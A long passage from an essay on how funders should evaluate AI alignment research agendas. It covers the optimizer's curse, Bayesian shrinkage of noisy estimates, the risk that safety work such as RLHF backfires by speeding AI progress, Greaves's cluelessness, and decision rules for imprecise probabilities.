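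This doesn't directly contradict Lindsey, because ARC's goal requires predicting what a network will do, and someone can know what every neuron responds to without being able to do that. But within two months, two groups of experts with access to much of the same research moved in opposite directions on a question that affects the odds of several agendas. Christiano thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work than ambitious interpretability, but he calls both extremely hard.

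Well-resourced teams have tried the complete-explanation approach and moved on. This also makes a grant for it less likely to duplicate other work, but their moving on is evidence against the approach.

### How far apart honest estimates can be

Small disagreements about stages compound. Suppose an agenda has five stages and, on middle estimates, a 5% overall chance of success. If an optimist multiplies the middle estimate for every stage by 1.5 and a pessimist divides it by 1.5, their overall estimates each differ from 5% by a factor of 1.5^5, or about 7.6. The optimist gets 38% and the pessimist 0.66%, although neither has an outlandish view of any one stage. This spread is a reason to think in ranges instead of single numbers.

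Under the illustrative grant's other assumptions, the spread doesn't change the decision for a funder who compares the grant with the safe bet and counts only people alive today. A success probability of 38% gives a difference probability of about 1 in 130, and 0.66% gives about 1 in 7,600. Both are far above the break-even figure of 1 in 1.4 million. The success probability would have to fall to about 1 in 28,000 for the grant to do no better than the safe bet.

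Few people who have studied an agenda closely and still think it worth discussing would put its chances that low. But the argument assumes that the 20% and the 10% are right, and there is even less evidence for them than for the success probability. Neither Wentworth nor Christiano has published a separate estimate of how likely developers are to use a finished result.

The spread in stated odds matters much more to a funder choosing between agendas. If one agenda's leader claims a 50% chance of success and another's claims 10%, the difference may come entirely from temperament or from what each counts as success. A funder who backs the highest figure will tend to choose the agenda whose leader has most overestimated its odds.

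## The optimizer's curse in choosing between research agendas

A funder who knew how optimistic each agenda's leader was could correct for it, but would still tend to be disappointed after choosing the agenda with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value turns out worse than its estimate on average, even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Random errors don't cancel out in the chosen option, because choosing the highest estimate favors estimates that are too high.

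### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Their simplest example, which *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with independent errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average. An analyst who picks the option with the highest estimate will therefore get, on average, 0.85 less than estimated.

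Adding options makes the problem worse. Suppose a funder compares 20 equally good agendas using estimates whose errors have standard deviation s. The highest estimate will be about 1.9s too high on average. It will be too low only if all 20 estimates are too low, which has about a one-in-a-million chance. With 30 options, the average excess is about 2s, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

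The size of the errors matters more than the number of options. Estimates of an agenda's value can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so it helps to use a base-10 logarithmic scale, on which 1 means a factor of 10 and 2 a factor of 100. If s is 1 on this scale, a typical error is a factor of ten, and the highest-rated of the 20 agendas will typically look more than 70 times as good as it is.

As the options' true values move further apart, the best one becomes easier to identify, but the expected disappointment shrinks slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their original simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart. The analyst picks the best option 73% of the time in that case, so a funder can usually choose well and still regularly get less than it expected.

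An inflated estimate does harm when the funder uses it to decide whether an agenda beats a safe bet, or when some estimates are much noisier than others. If the funder is only choosing among 20 equally good agendas, the inflation does no harm, since any of them would do.

Specialists in decision-making make the same mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 recent papers on data-driven decisions in *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's result. All but two relied on an evaluation method that makes the chosen decision rule look better than it is.

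### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to begin with a prior, a belief about how good options of this kind tend to be. The analyst then moves each estimate towards the prior, moving the noisier ones further, and ranks the options by the results. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, the formula is:

corrected estimate = prior mean + k × (estimate − prior mean)

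Here k is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior and error variances, where a variance is the standard deviation squared. An estimate with no error has a k of 1 and is unchanged, while a very noisy one has a k close to 0 and moves nearly all the way to the prior mean.

As an illustration, suppose a funder measures an agenda's value as a multiple of the good that the same money would do if spent on the safe bet. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the funder's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a typical agenda is about as good as the safe bet, and about two thirds of agendas are between a tenth as good and ten times as good. The funder estimates agenda A at 2 on this scale, with an error of 0.5, and agenda B at 3, with an error of 2. At face value, A is 100 times as good as the safe bet and B is 1,000 times as good.

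| Step | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 ÷ (1 + error²) | 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 | 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2 |
| Corrected estimate = k × estimate | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |
| Middle value = 10 to that power | About 40 | About 4 |
| Remaining variance = error² ÷ (1 + error²) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Exponent for the average = corrected estimate + 1.15 × remaining variance | 1.83 | 1.52 |
| Expected value = 10 to that power | About 68 | About 33 |

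The fifth row is needed because the mean of such a quantity is higher than its median. For example, if an agenda is equally likely to be worth 40 or 0.4, which are ten times 4 and a tenth of 4, its mean value is about 20. The multiplier of 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10.

After the correction, A ranks above B instead of below it. If the two errors are independent, there is only a 16% chance that B is the better agenda. B's original estimate would have had to be about 35,000, not 1,000, for the two to tie after the correction. But B is still worth 33 times as much as the safe bet, so there is still a case for funding it.

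### How much depends on the prior

The correction removes the bias only if the prior is right, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out. Suppose the funder believes that agendas vary more widely and gives the prior a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1. A's expected value is then about 140 and B's is about 6,300, which is higher than B's estimate before the correction. B ranks first again, although A is still more likely to be the better agenda.

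Almost half of that 6,300 comes from cases in which B is more than 1.4 million times as good as the safe bet. For a $20 million grant, that would mean saving more people than the 8 billion now alive. A funder who counts only present people has to rule those cases out, but B would still be worth about 3,200. Under this prior, B ranks higher because of a small chance that it is enormously valuable, so someone who distrusts fanatical reasoning has reason to distrust this ranking too.

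In some fields the prior can come from data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and the blogger's own paper both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. This method treats the options as a group and uses all of them to estimate how widely their true values vary. A mineral explorer could do this with past prospects. Alignment funders have very few finished agendas to learn from, so their prior is mostly another judgement.

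One critic concludes that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic for charitable projects with poorly understood uncertainties. Another participant replies that a funder can also worry too much about the curse and end up favouring reliable options that do little good. The example supports both points, since doubling the width of one prior multiplied B's value by about 190.

### Karnofsky's argument and the reply

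Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, applied this reasoning to charity in 2011. He argued that donors should combine each explicit expected-value estimate, even an unbiased one, with a prior about how much good donations usually do, rather than take the estimate literally. On this view, a rough calculation should hardly change a donor's mind, however large its result.

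His argument offers an answer to Pascal's mugging. Suppose that on a linear scale the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the error in an estimate has a standard deviation equal to the estimate. An estimate of x then shrinks to x ÷ (1 + x²), so an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Once the estimate exceeds 1, each zero that Bostrom's mugger adds to his offer makes it worth less, because the error grows along with the estimate.

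A critic replied that this kind of adjustment doesn't defeat the case for giving to reduce existential risk. The main objection was that the priors give some events extremely low probabilities, and nobody has good enough reasons for such confidence. For example, the illustrative prior for agendas A and B puts the chance that an agenda is ten billion times as good as the safe bet at about 1 in 10^23. Hardly any evidence could overcome odds like that, although human extinction would affect billions of people and possibly all their descendants.

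Karnofsky answered that his prior was about how good an action is compared with other actions, not about how many lives it saves. Suppose a donor estimates that one action has a 1-in-10-billion chance of saving 10^30 lives, and that another has a 50% chance of saving one life. The donor might have overestimated the tiny chance, but might also have left out the indirect benefits of saving one person, who could go on to help others and so have a small chance of a very large effect.

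He also denied that a tiny probability prevents anyone from changing their mind. If a friend picks a random whole number between 1 and 10^100, each number has a 1 in 10^100 chance of being picked, but once the friend names a number, it is more likely than not the right one. This is because the friend would have been very unlikely to name that particular number by mistake. An argument for an alignment agenda is much weaker evidence, because people often make persuasive arguments for research that later fails.

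Karnofsky and Yudkowsky agreed on more than this exchange suggests. Karnofsky accepted that the adjustment doesn't rule out existential-risk charities in general. He thought it defeats the case for a charity that relies on the size of the stakes and has no strong argument that it can make a difference. Yudkowsky also opposed arguing from low probabilities of large impacts, because he thought some ways to reduce existential risk had at least a medium chance of working. They still disagreed about how strong a charity's case needed to be.

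Coefficient Giving leans towards safer grants because it suspects its own estimates are too optimistic. This is cruder than Smith and Winkler's correction, which depends on how noisy an estimate is, not on how likely the project is to fail. A lottery ticket with a known 1-in-1,000 chance of winning is a long shot, but its estimated value needs no correction. The estimate for a programme that is nearly certain to do some good may need a large correction if nobody knows how much good it will do.

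The funder also sets a minimum expected return for grants, and the projects that meet it will include a disproportionate number of overestimated ones. It doesn't require consensus, because it thinks committees filter out unusual ideas. That may be right, but averaging independent estimates would reduce the curse. The average of four has half the error of one, so in the example of 20 equal agendas, averaging four independent opinions about each would cut the winner's expected excess from about 1.9s to about 0.9s.

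### How noisy judgements of alignment research are

The size of the correction depends on how much error people's judgements of research contain, which is hard to measure when nobody knows the right answers. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experienced researchers agree about proposals for AI safety research, then tested whether AI models could predict the researchers' preferences.

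Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored 135 AI-written proposals, with four scoring each. Working alone, they agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion, people outside the pair shared that preference 68% of the time.

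Baig and colleagues also classified the reasons for disagreement. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, an error that a funder can easily remove.

These agreement rates show roughly how far to shrink a judgement. Suppose each researcher's view of the gap between two proposals combines a shared component with a personal one that is equally noisy for every researcher, and both follow bell curves. An agreement rate of 53% then implies that only about 9% of the variance in one person's view is shared. By the same formula as before, a funder should cut the gap that a lone researcher sees by about 90%. At 68% agreement, the cut is a little under half. Even these cuts may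 be too small, because researchers can share mistakes that agreement rates don't detect.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. They estimated that other experts would match these preferences 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and most other models did no better than chance. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

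With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little. But Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. A model that does well on other tasks may therefore still judge safety research poorly.

AI models do better at finding flaws in experimental designs. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed proposals from published machine-learning papers and paired each with a deliberately flawed version. Claude Opus 5 picked the sounder version 77.9% of the time. Models tended to pick flawed designs that looked more specific or more conventional. A funder who relied on them could therefore underrate unusual agendas that most people overlook, and averaging many models' judgments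 wouldn't remove a bias they share.

The proposals in *TASTE* were for practical experiments, so they were probably easier to judge than a decade-long theoretical agenda like MIRI's. The preferences also reflect researchers' opinions of the proposals, not the results of carrying them out.

### When the correction sinks a long shot

At face value, the illustrative $20 million grant is worth about 1,400 times as much as the safe bet. The table shows the grant's corrected value as a multiple of the safe bet's. The prior again has a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, but its mean varies from row to row.

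| How good a typical agenda is | Estimate typically off by a factor of 3 | Off by a factor of 10 | Off by a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the safe bet | 560 | 140 | 36 |
| A hundredth as good | 220 | 14 | 0.9 |
| A thousandth as good | 140 | 4.5 | 0.14 |

In the first row, no amount of noise in the estimate makes the grant worse than the safe bet. Even a funder who ignored the estimate would value the grant at 14 times the safe bet, because a few excellent agendas raise the average value well above that of a typical agenda. The grant is worth less than the safe bet only if agendas usually do far less good than the safe bet and the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

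Published estimates support both of the first two rows. By Todd's figures, spending on existential risk is nearly three times as cost-effective as the safe bet. By Lewis's 2018 figure of $9,200 per year of life, it is about 160 times less cost-effective than the safe bet. A funder with only a rough estimate for a particular agenda should turn the grant down if they agree with Lewis, but if they agree with Todd, they should still make it and expect less from it than the estimate suggests.

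The pessimistic version of the grant has much less room for error, because its estimated value before the correction is only 1.4 times that of the safe bet. If a typical agenda is a hundredth as good as the safe bet, the correction puts this version below the safe bet even when its estimate is typically off by only a factor of 3.

Correcting for the optimizer's curse can change the ranking of research agendas only if some estimates are noisier than others or the funder has different priors for different agendas. Otherwise, the correction lowers the high estimates but leaves them in the same order. An error that inflates every agenda's estimate equally, such as overestimating the chance that developers will use a result, doesn't change the order either, but it makes all the agendas look too good compared with the safe bet.

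Better evidence can also restore an agenda's rank. Suppose the funder paid for an independent review of agenda B, and the review reduced the error from 2 to 1 while leaving the estimate at 1,000. With the original prior, B's corrected value would rise from 33 to about 120, ahead of A's 68. If the review instead cut the estimate to 100, B's corrected value would be about 38, still behind A's. The funder can't know the result in advance, but either one would be a better basis for a $20 million decision than the original estimate.

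## Research that could backfire, and whether help and harm cancel

Alignment research can increase the danger it aims to reduce, and the chance that it does is the backfire risk. Every calculation so far has left this risk out by treating a failed grant as only wasted money. A grant with a 1-in-1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1-in-500 chance of causing one is worse than no grant.

### Faster progress in AI

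The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. Paul Christiano started working on it at OpenAI in 2017 as groundwork for more ambitious ways of supervising AI. OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT, whose launch in late 2022 drew many billions of dollars into the field.

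Christiano defended the work on RLHF in 2023, arguing that researchers can't get far with the harder alignment problems until someone has put the simple solutions into practice. He thought developers would have arrived at RLHF anyway, and that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have let people underestimate AI for longer, making progress more abrupt once they noticed. He guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

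Richard Ngo, in *What just happened?* (2026), doubts this defence. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, cites OpenAI's report that people preferred the answers of a small RLHF-trained model to those of a model more than 100 times its size. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently did without RLHF, gave "fairly unhinged" answers. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said of his company's experience, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." The size comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please that kind of judge. The other two pieces of evidence do suggest that RLHF mattered to ChatGPT's success.

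They don't show that Christiano's early work mattered if others would soon have done the same work. Ngo answers that the people most likely to have done so were also alignment researchers, who were excusing their own work with the same argument.

Estimates of the time lost to ChatGPT's release vary severalfold. Christiano put it at 1 to 4 weeks. Oliver Habryka, a critic, put it at 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks.

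*Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains why lost time matters. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Estimating how much risk the lost weeks add requires knowing how much a week of safety research reduces risk, and according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured that.

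Suppose an extra year of preparation would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. Each lost week would then raise the risk by about 0.02 points, or 1 in 5,200, and losing a little over five weeks would cancel the benefit of the illustrative grant. The pessimistic version of the grant, with a 1-in-a-million chance of success, would do net harm if it brought advanced AI forward by an hour.

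Ngo thinks Christiano's argument about abrupt progress has held up poorly. Safety researchers used versions of it to justify speeding up one input to AI after another, each time assuming that some other input would limit progress later. Some of them now expect AI to improve itself through better software alone. If they are right, the early work only made that happen sooner.

Sam Marks, who leads an Anthropic team working on how people can supervise AI, replied to Ngo that the benefits need counting too. He accepts that alignment work speeds up commercial use, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But he argues that today's models could do great damage and mostly don't, and that they write out much of their reasoning in text people can read. Ngo thinks most of this was luck, and that nobody can reliably tell what would have happened otherwise. He doesn't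 claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

A similar dispute now concerns AI systems that do alignment research. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues against making models better at philosophy and other messy reasoning for the sake of alignment, since general AI research probably needs the same skills. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and the trick later inspired new training methods across the field.

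A reader who builds philosophy training data replied that companies already push so hard on general research skills that outsiders can add little, and that skill in moral philosophy should hardly carry over to engineering. The essay's author would reconsider if someone improved a narrow skill by a method that had no wider use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the further concern that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

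### False assurance

Research can also make developers too confident. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has a 50% chance of releasing a new system, and that the system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if released. The total risk is 5%. A new safety technique cuts the 10% to 8%, but the company trusts it so much that the chance of release rises to 70%. The total risk rises to 5.6%, even though the technique works.

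Safety benchmarks can easily give developers confidence they haven't earned. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that scores on many of them closely track general capability and the computing power used in training. A company can therefore report progress on safety by building a bigger model. Some of that progress may be real, but safety research didn't produce it. High scores can also mislead. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), if a model passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it fails are more informative, because anyone claiming the model is safe has to rule out those failures.

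A company can also give false assurance without help from safety research. A former member of DeepMind's communications staff, commenting on Ngo's post, recalled that the approved answer for researchers asked about existential risk was that the company's AI would be "safe by design", since a team of experts was building it. The company's safety team could publish more freely on the subject only after months of internal argument. This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show that DeepMind released anything sooner as a result.

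Christiano doubted in 2023 that visible faults force companies to look for deep solutions. He expected them to patch the faults by cruder means, or to adopt RLHF later. But another commenter on Ngo's post pointed out that companies risk lawsuits and regulation if they release an obviously misbehaving AI, so fixing the obvious faults removes an obstacle to release.

If that is right, research on faults that customers notice is the most likely to backfire in this way. MIRI's theory of ideal reasoners carried much less risk, because it was unlikely to lead any company to release a product.

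### Talent and a good name

DeepMind's move into language models is a well-documented case of a safety researcher strengthening a developer. DeepMind had paid little attention to such models before it hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. According to a book by Sebastian Mallaby that Ngo quotes, Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". He started DeepMind's first large language model project in 2020 and led the development of Sparrow, an RLHF-trained chatbot that Ngo considers important for the later Gemini models.

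Irving eventually left for a government institute. He wrote that he had hoped the safety benefits of such work would outweigh the risks of faster progress. He still thought this was often correct, but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

Marks explained that safety research might lend a company legitimacy because a recruiter can tell candidates for any job that working there indirectly supports the safety team. He thought this concern made a lot of sense but wouldn't publicly disown the "AI safety" label over it, because he prefers to argue about particular pieces of research. He does think that people who want to improve the world should generally join independent evaluators, government institutes or safety teams before they help a favourite company go faster. Ngo replied that the larger problem was how people reason, since they can nearly always imagine a future in which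 the work they already want to do turns out to help.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite worry, that safety research slows down the wrong companies. Cautious developers adopt each new safeguard and lose time, while reckless ones ignore it, attract more investment and take the lead. The author admits that the weakest premise is that caution slows a company down, and RLHF is a counterexample, since it helped OpenAI sell its product. The two worries therefore apply to different research. A safeguard that improves the product may speed everyone up, while a burdensome one may handicap whoever adopts it. For the second problem, the author proposes regulation that binds every company.

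Alignment research that succeeds could still do harm if the wrong people use it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because they give people finer control over what an AI does. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use the same techniques. Neither paper recommends stopping alignment research, and the first treats its net effect on misuse as a question to investigate.

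### Rival gods and equal chances

A sceptic can say that the small chance of the research helping and the small chance of it doing harm cancel, as a god who punishes believers is supposed to cancel Pascal's God. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek explains that a rival god has to offer an infinite reward, or Pascal's God outweighs him. A rival who does offer one needn't be equally credible, because a millionth of an infinite reward is still infinite, so expected value gives no reason to prefer either god. Craig Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, disputes the ambitious version of this objection that people usually put forward.

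With finite stakes, equally large helps and harms cancel only if they are equally likely. If harm is a millionth as likely as help, it offsets only a millionth of the expected benefit. The table shows what the illustrative grant is worth at different levels of backfire risk, assuming that the catastrophe it might cause would also kill all 8 billion people alive today.

| Chance of averting a catastrophe | Chance of causing one | Expected lives saved |
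|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in a million | 0 | 8 million |
| 1,000 in a million | 500 in a million | 4 million |
| 1,000 in a million | 990 in a million | 80,000 |
| 1,000 in a million | 999 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1,000 in a million | 999.5 in a million | 4,000 |
| 1,000 in a million | 1,000 in a million | 0 |
| 1,000 in a million | 1,100 in a million | −800,000 |

The safe bet saves about 5,700 people, which corresponds to a net chance of about 0.7 in a million. The grant is beneficial and yet worse than the safe bet only if its chance of harm is below its chance of help but within about 0.07% of it. If the chance of harm is lower than that, the grant is the better choice, and if it is higher than the chance of help, the grant is dangerous. Nothing about RLHF or Irving's career suggests that the two chances are that close.

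The pessimistic version of the grant leaves much less room for the research to backfire. It has only a 1-in-a-million chance of helping, so it falls behind the safe bet once its chance of causing a catastrophe passes about 1 in 3.5 million, or 29% of its chance of helping.

Even for the stronger version, the funder's expected value can be zero when the true effect almost certainly isn't. Suppose the funder thinks the chance of harm is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 2 in 1,000. The probability that it falls within 0.07% of the grant's 1 in 1,000 chance of helping is about 1 in 1,400. But the funder's average estimate of the harm is exactly 1 in 1,000, so the grant has an expected value of zero and the funder should choose the safe bet. If a study could reveal the true chance of harm beforehand, the funder would make the grant only when it was more likely to help than harm,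 which would be worth about 2 million lives in expectation. Evidence about the sign of the effect is therefore worth far more than the safe bet, even to a funder with no idea what it will show.

### Mirror images and conflicting reasons

Whether a funder should hold such evenly balanced beliefs depends on why it is uncertain. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) separates two kinds of case. In one, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change who meets whom and even which children they conceive. These long-run effects almost certainly outweigh the help itself, and they won't cancel, because random steps in opposite directions seldom end exactly where they started. After 10,000 steps of equal size, the typical distance from the start is about 100 steps.

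Greaves argues that this "simple" cluelessness poses no problem for decisions. For any story in which helping the lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which ignoring her does. A reasonable person gives both stories the same credence, so the unforeseeable effects contribute nothing to the difference in expected value.

"Complex" cluelessness arises when there are particular reasons to expect one option to have better hidden effects than another, other reasons to expect worse, and no clear way to weigh them. In Greaves's example, malaria nets save children, which changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The safe bet's estimate of 5,700 lives saved therefore also leaves out some of its effects.

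In most alignment research, as with the nets, the possible harms and benefits don't cancel by symmetry. The argument that RLHF made chatbots profitable and brought in investment has no equally plausible counterpart in which refusing to develop RLHF did the same. Christiano's claim that delay would have made later progress more abrupt points the other way, but it rests on different facts. A funder has to judge which argument is stronger, and giving each half the credence merely because they conflict would be arbitrary. Many everyday accidents, such as a researcher missing a train, can be ignored because a grant could as easily prevent them as cause them.

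Greaves isn't sure how deep the problem goes. People choose careers and governments set taxes amid the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most of them still manage to decide. A funder could settle on its best estimate, or decide that no single estimate is justified and work with a range that includes both help and harm.

### Finding the sign

A funder assessing a particular agenda can start by finding out who would use the result and whether they would pay for it. If companies want a technique because it makes their products sell, the faster AI progress it brings is a harm. The funder should then discount both the harm and the benefit for the chance that the companies would have developed the technique anyway. One commenter on Ngo's post called it "accounting fraud" to treat only the good effects as one's own doing. If RLHF was inevitable, Christiano deserves little blame for the investment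 it attracted and equally little credit for the alignment research it made possible.

Experiments can settle part of the question. *Safetywashing* recommends research goals that are measurably distinct from general capabilities. A funder could compare equally capable models, some trained with the technique and some without. If the safety gain disappears, the technique was mostly making models more capable. If the gain remains, the funder still has to find out whether it holds up when people try to break it.

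*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) offers a checklist for the same purpose. Researchers use it to explain how their project might speed up general capabilities, whether its tasks normally count as capabilities research, and whether the skill it improves correlates with general cognitive ability. Because researchers have a stake in the answers, a funder would learn more by also giving the list to a critic. A project that helps safety more than capabilities can still do harm by leaving less time for alignment work, since some of that work has to happen in sequence and extra staff can't make up for a lost year.

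ARC's agenda shows how the risk of backfiring can change as research advances. Its work on random networks gives companies little to sell, but tools that explained real networks might also help developers improve them. Ngo is somewhat worried that Christiano's current research will turn out like RLHF, though Ngo hasn't examined it closely. Ngo wants researchers to say publicly which beliefs their plans depend on, and to acknowledge when events disprove them. A funder could ask researchers to commit to this before paying the first instalment.

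### Limiting the worst case

Coefficient Giving accepts that nearly all ambitious grants could turn out badly, and aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable. Applied literally, that standard would rule out much alignment research, because the worst case is helping to cause the catastrophe the research is meant to prevent. The funder has to consider how likely the worst case is, and whether it can stop funding the work before the harm becomes hard to undo.

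*Misalignment or misuse?* proposes that alignment papers routinely include a short assessment of whether malicious people could use the technique. Researchers can also keep results to themselves. MIRI made its research secret by default because it feared speeding up AI. According to Ngo, a researcher known as Janus knew for more than a year that models do better when they write out their reasoning, but did not publicise it widely.

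Marks objects that secrecy hinders science because other people can't check or build on the work. It also hurts the researchers. In 2023 a Prague group called ACS discussed several ways to make language models more capable, and decided not to pursue them or write them up. One of its members reported that nobody gives credit for steps not taken, and that for some years the group struggled to keep staff and raise money. A funder could partly make up for this by reading the unpublished work and counting it when the group next applies.

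## When no single probability can be justified

When the evidence doesn't single out one probability that an agenda will make a difference, a funder can use a range of probabilities, called an imprecise credence, instead of a best estimate.

### What an imprecise credence is

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger pulling objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Nobody has statistics on what such strangers carry, so it is hard to justify being exactly 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste, rather than 18% or 91%. A range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit the evidence better, though Elga argues against using one. Clifton, in *You probably already like imprecise probabilities*, imagines a friend who puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 0.50496847. Most people would find that silly,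 and Clifton thinks the only question is how imprecise a belief should be in a given case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a belief to a committee whose members each hold a precise view. For the illustrative grant, one member might accept an agenda leader's claim of a 50% chance of technical success. With the same 20% and 10% for the later steps, the difference probability is 1 in 100. Another member might halve the 1 in 5 million implied by Kosonen's cautious assumptions, to be safe. The committee's range then runs from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100. Research agendas without precedent tend to have ranges this wide because nobody can count past successes or calculate the odds from a well-understood mechanism.

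A probability can be low or imprecise without being both. For example, a ticket in a fair lottery with 10 million tickets has exactly a 1-in-10-million chance of winning.

An imprecise credence is hard to tell from a wide error bar around one number. A funder with an error bar can weight the values in the range by how likely it thinks they are, and then average them. If it considered every tenfold step between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 equally likely, the average would be about 1 in 1,150, and it would make the grant. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) asks whether people should sometimes suspend judgment instead. In a 2026 summary of the argument, DiGiovanni explains that the range in an imprecise credence doesn't express uncertainty about a true value that more thought would reveal. The evidence leaves the value unsettled, so a funder with an imprecise credence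 has no weights to average with.

Many people treat the two situations differently. In a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg made famous, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 blue or yellow ones in an unknown mix. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which suggests that they think blue is less likely than red. But they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices, but ambiguity aversion, a preference for options with known probabilities, explains them.

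The economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest instead that people suspect the person offering the bet has rigged it. A funder has a similar reason for caution when the applicant supplies the odds. But that suspicion is a reason to lower the estimate, which doesn't require a range of probabilities.

### Choosing with a range

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares six rules for choosing when a probability is given as a range. The most cautious is to judge each option by its expected value at the worst probability in the range. At 1 in 10 million, the illustrative grant saves an expected 800 of the 8 billion people alive today. The safe bet saves 5,700, so the funder chooses it.

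A less extreme rule gives some weight to the best case too:

value = α × highest expected value + (1 − α) × lowest expected value

Here α is the weight, from 0 to 1, given to the best case, and anyone who sets it below one half is averse to ambiguity. In the best case, the grant has a 1 in 100 chance of success and saves 80 million lives in expectation. The grant beats the safe bet if α × 80 million + (1 − α) × 800 is more than 5,700, which holds once α exceeds about 1 in 16,000. Someone who gave the best case only 1% of the weight would value the grant at about 800,000 lives.

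Under the unanimity rule, which decision theorists call maximality, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. The grant is better at 1 in 100 and the safe bet is better at 1 in 10 million, so the funder has no preference and may choose either. The EA Forum question *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* tentatively credits the rule to the economist Amartya Sen.

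The funder can have no preference between the options without thinking them equally good. If they were equal, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Here the safe bet could save 6,700 people instead of 5,700, or even a million, and the funder would still have no preference. The grant is clearly better only if the safe bet would save fewer than 800 people, and clearly worse only if the safe bet would save more than 80 million.

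A range of probabilities doesn't protect anyone from Pascal's mugger if its lowest value is above zero. Suppose Pascal's credence in the mugger's promise runs from 1 in 10^20 to 1 in 10^16. The mugger can offer enough happy days to make the bet worthwhile even at 1 in 10^20, and then Pascal should hand over his wallet under all three rules.

A range that includes zero is different, because zero multiplied by any finite payoff is still zero. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, treat such ranges as a separate problem for Pascal's original wager. Someone who judges a gamble by the lowest probability in its range will refuse every gamble whose range includes zero, even a sensible asteroid defence if the evidence is too coarse to rule zero out. Rethink Priorities' proposal for rounding down weakly supported probabilities has the same weakness.

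### Buchak on ambiguity and giving

The philosopher Lara Buchak applies the weighted rule to charity in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023). She compares three programmes that each add one unit of good on average. A steady programme adds it for certain. "Existential insurance" cuts the chance of an event worth −100 by one percentage point, and an "existential lottery" raises the chance of an event worth +100 by one percentage point. Alignment research aimed at averting a catastrophe is insurance in this sense.

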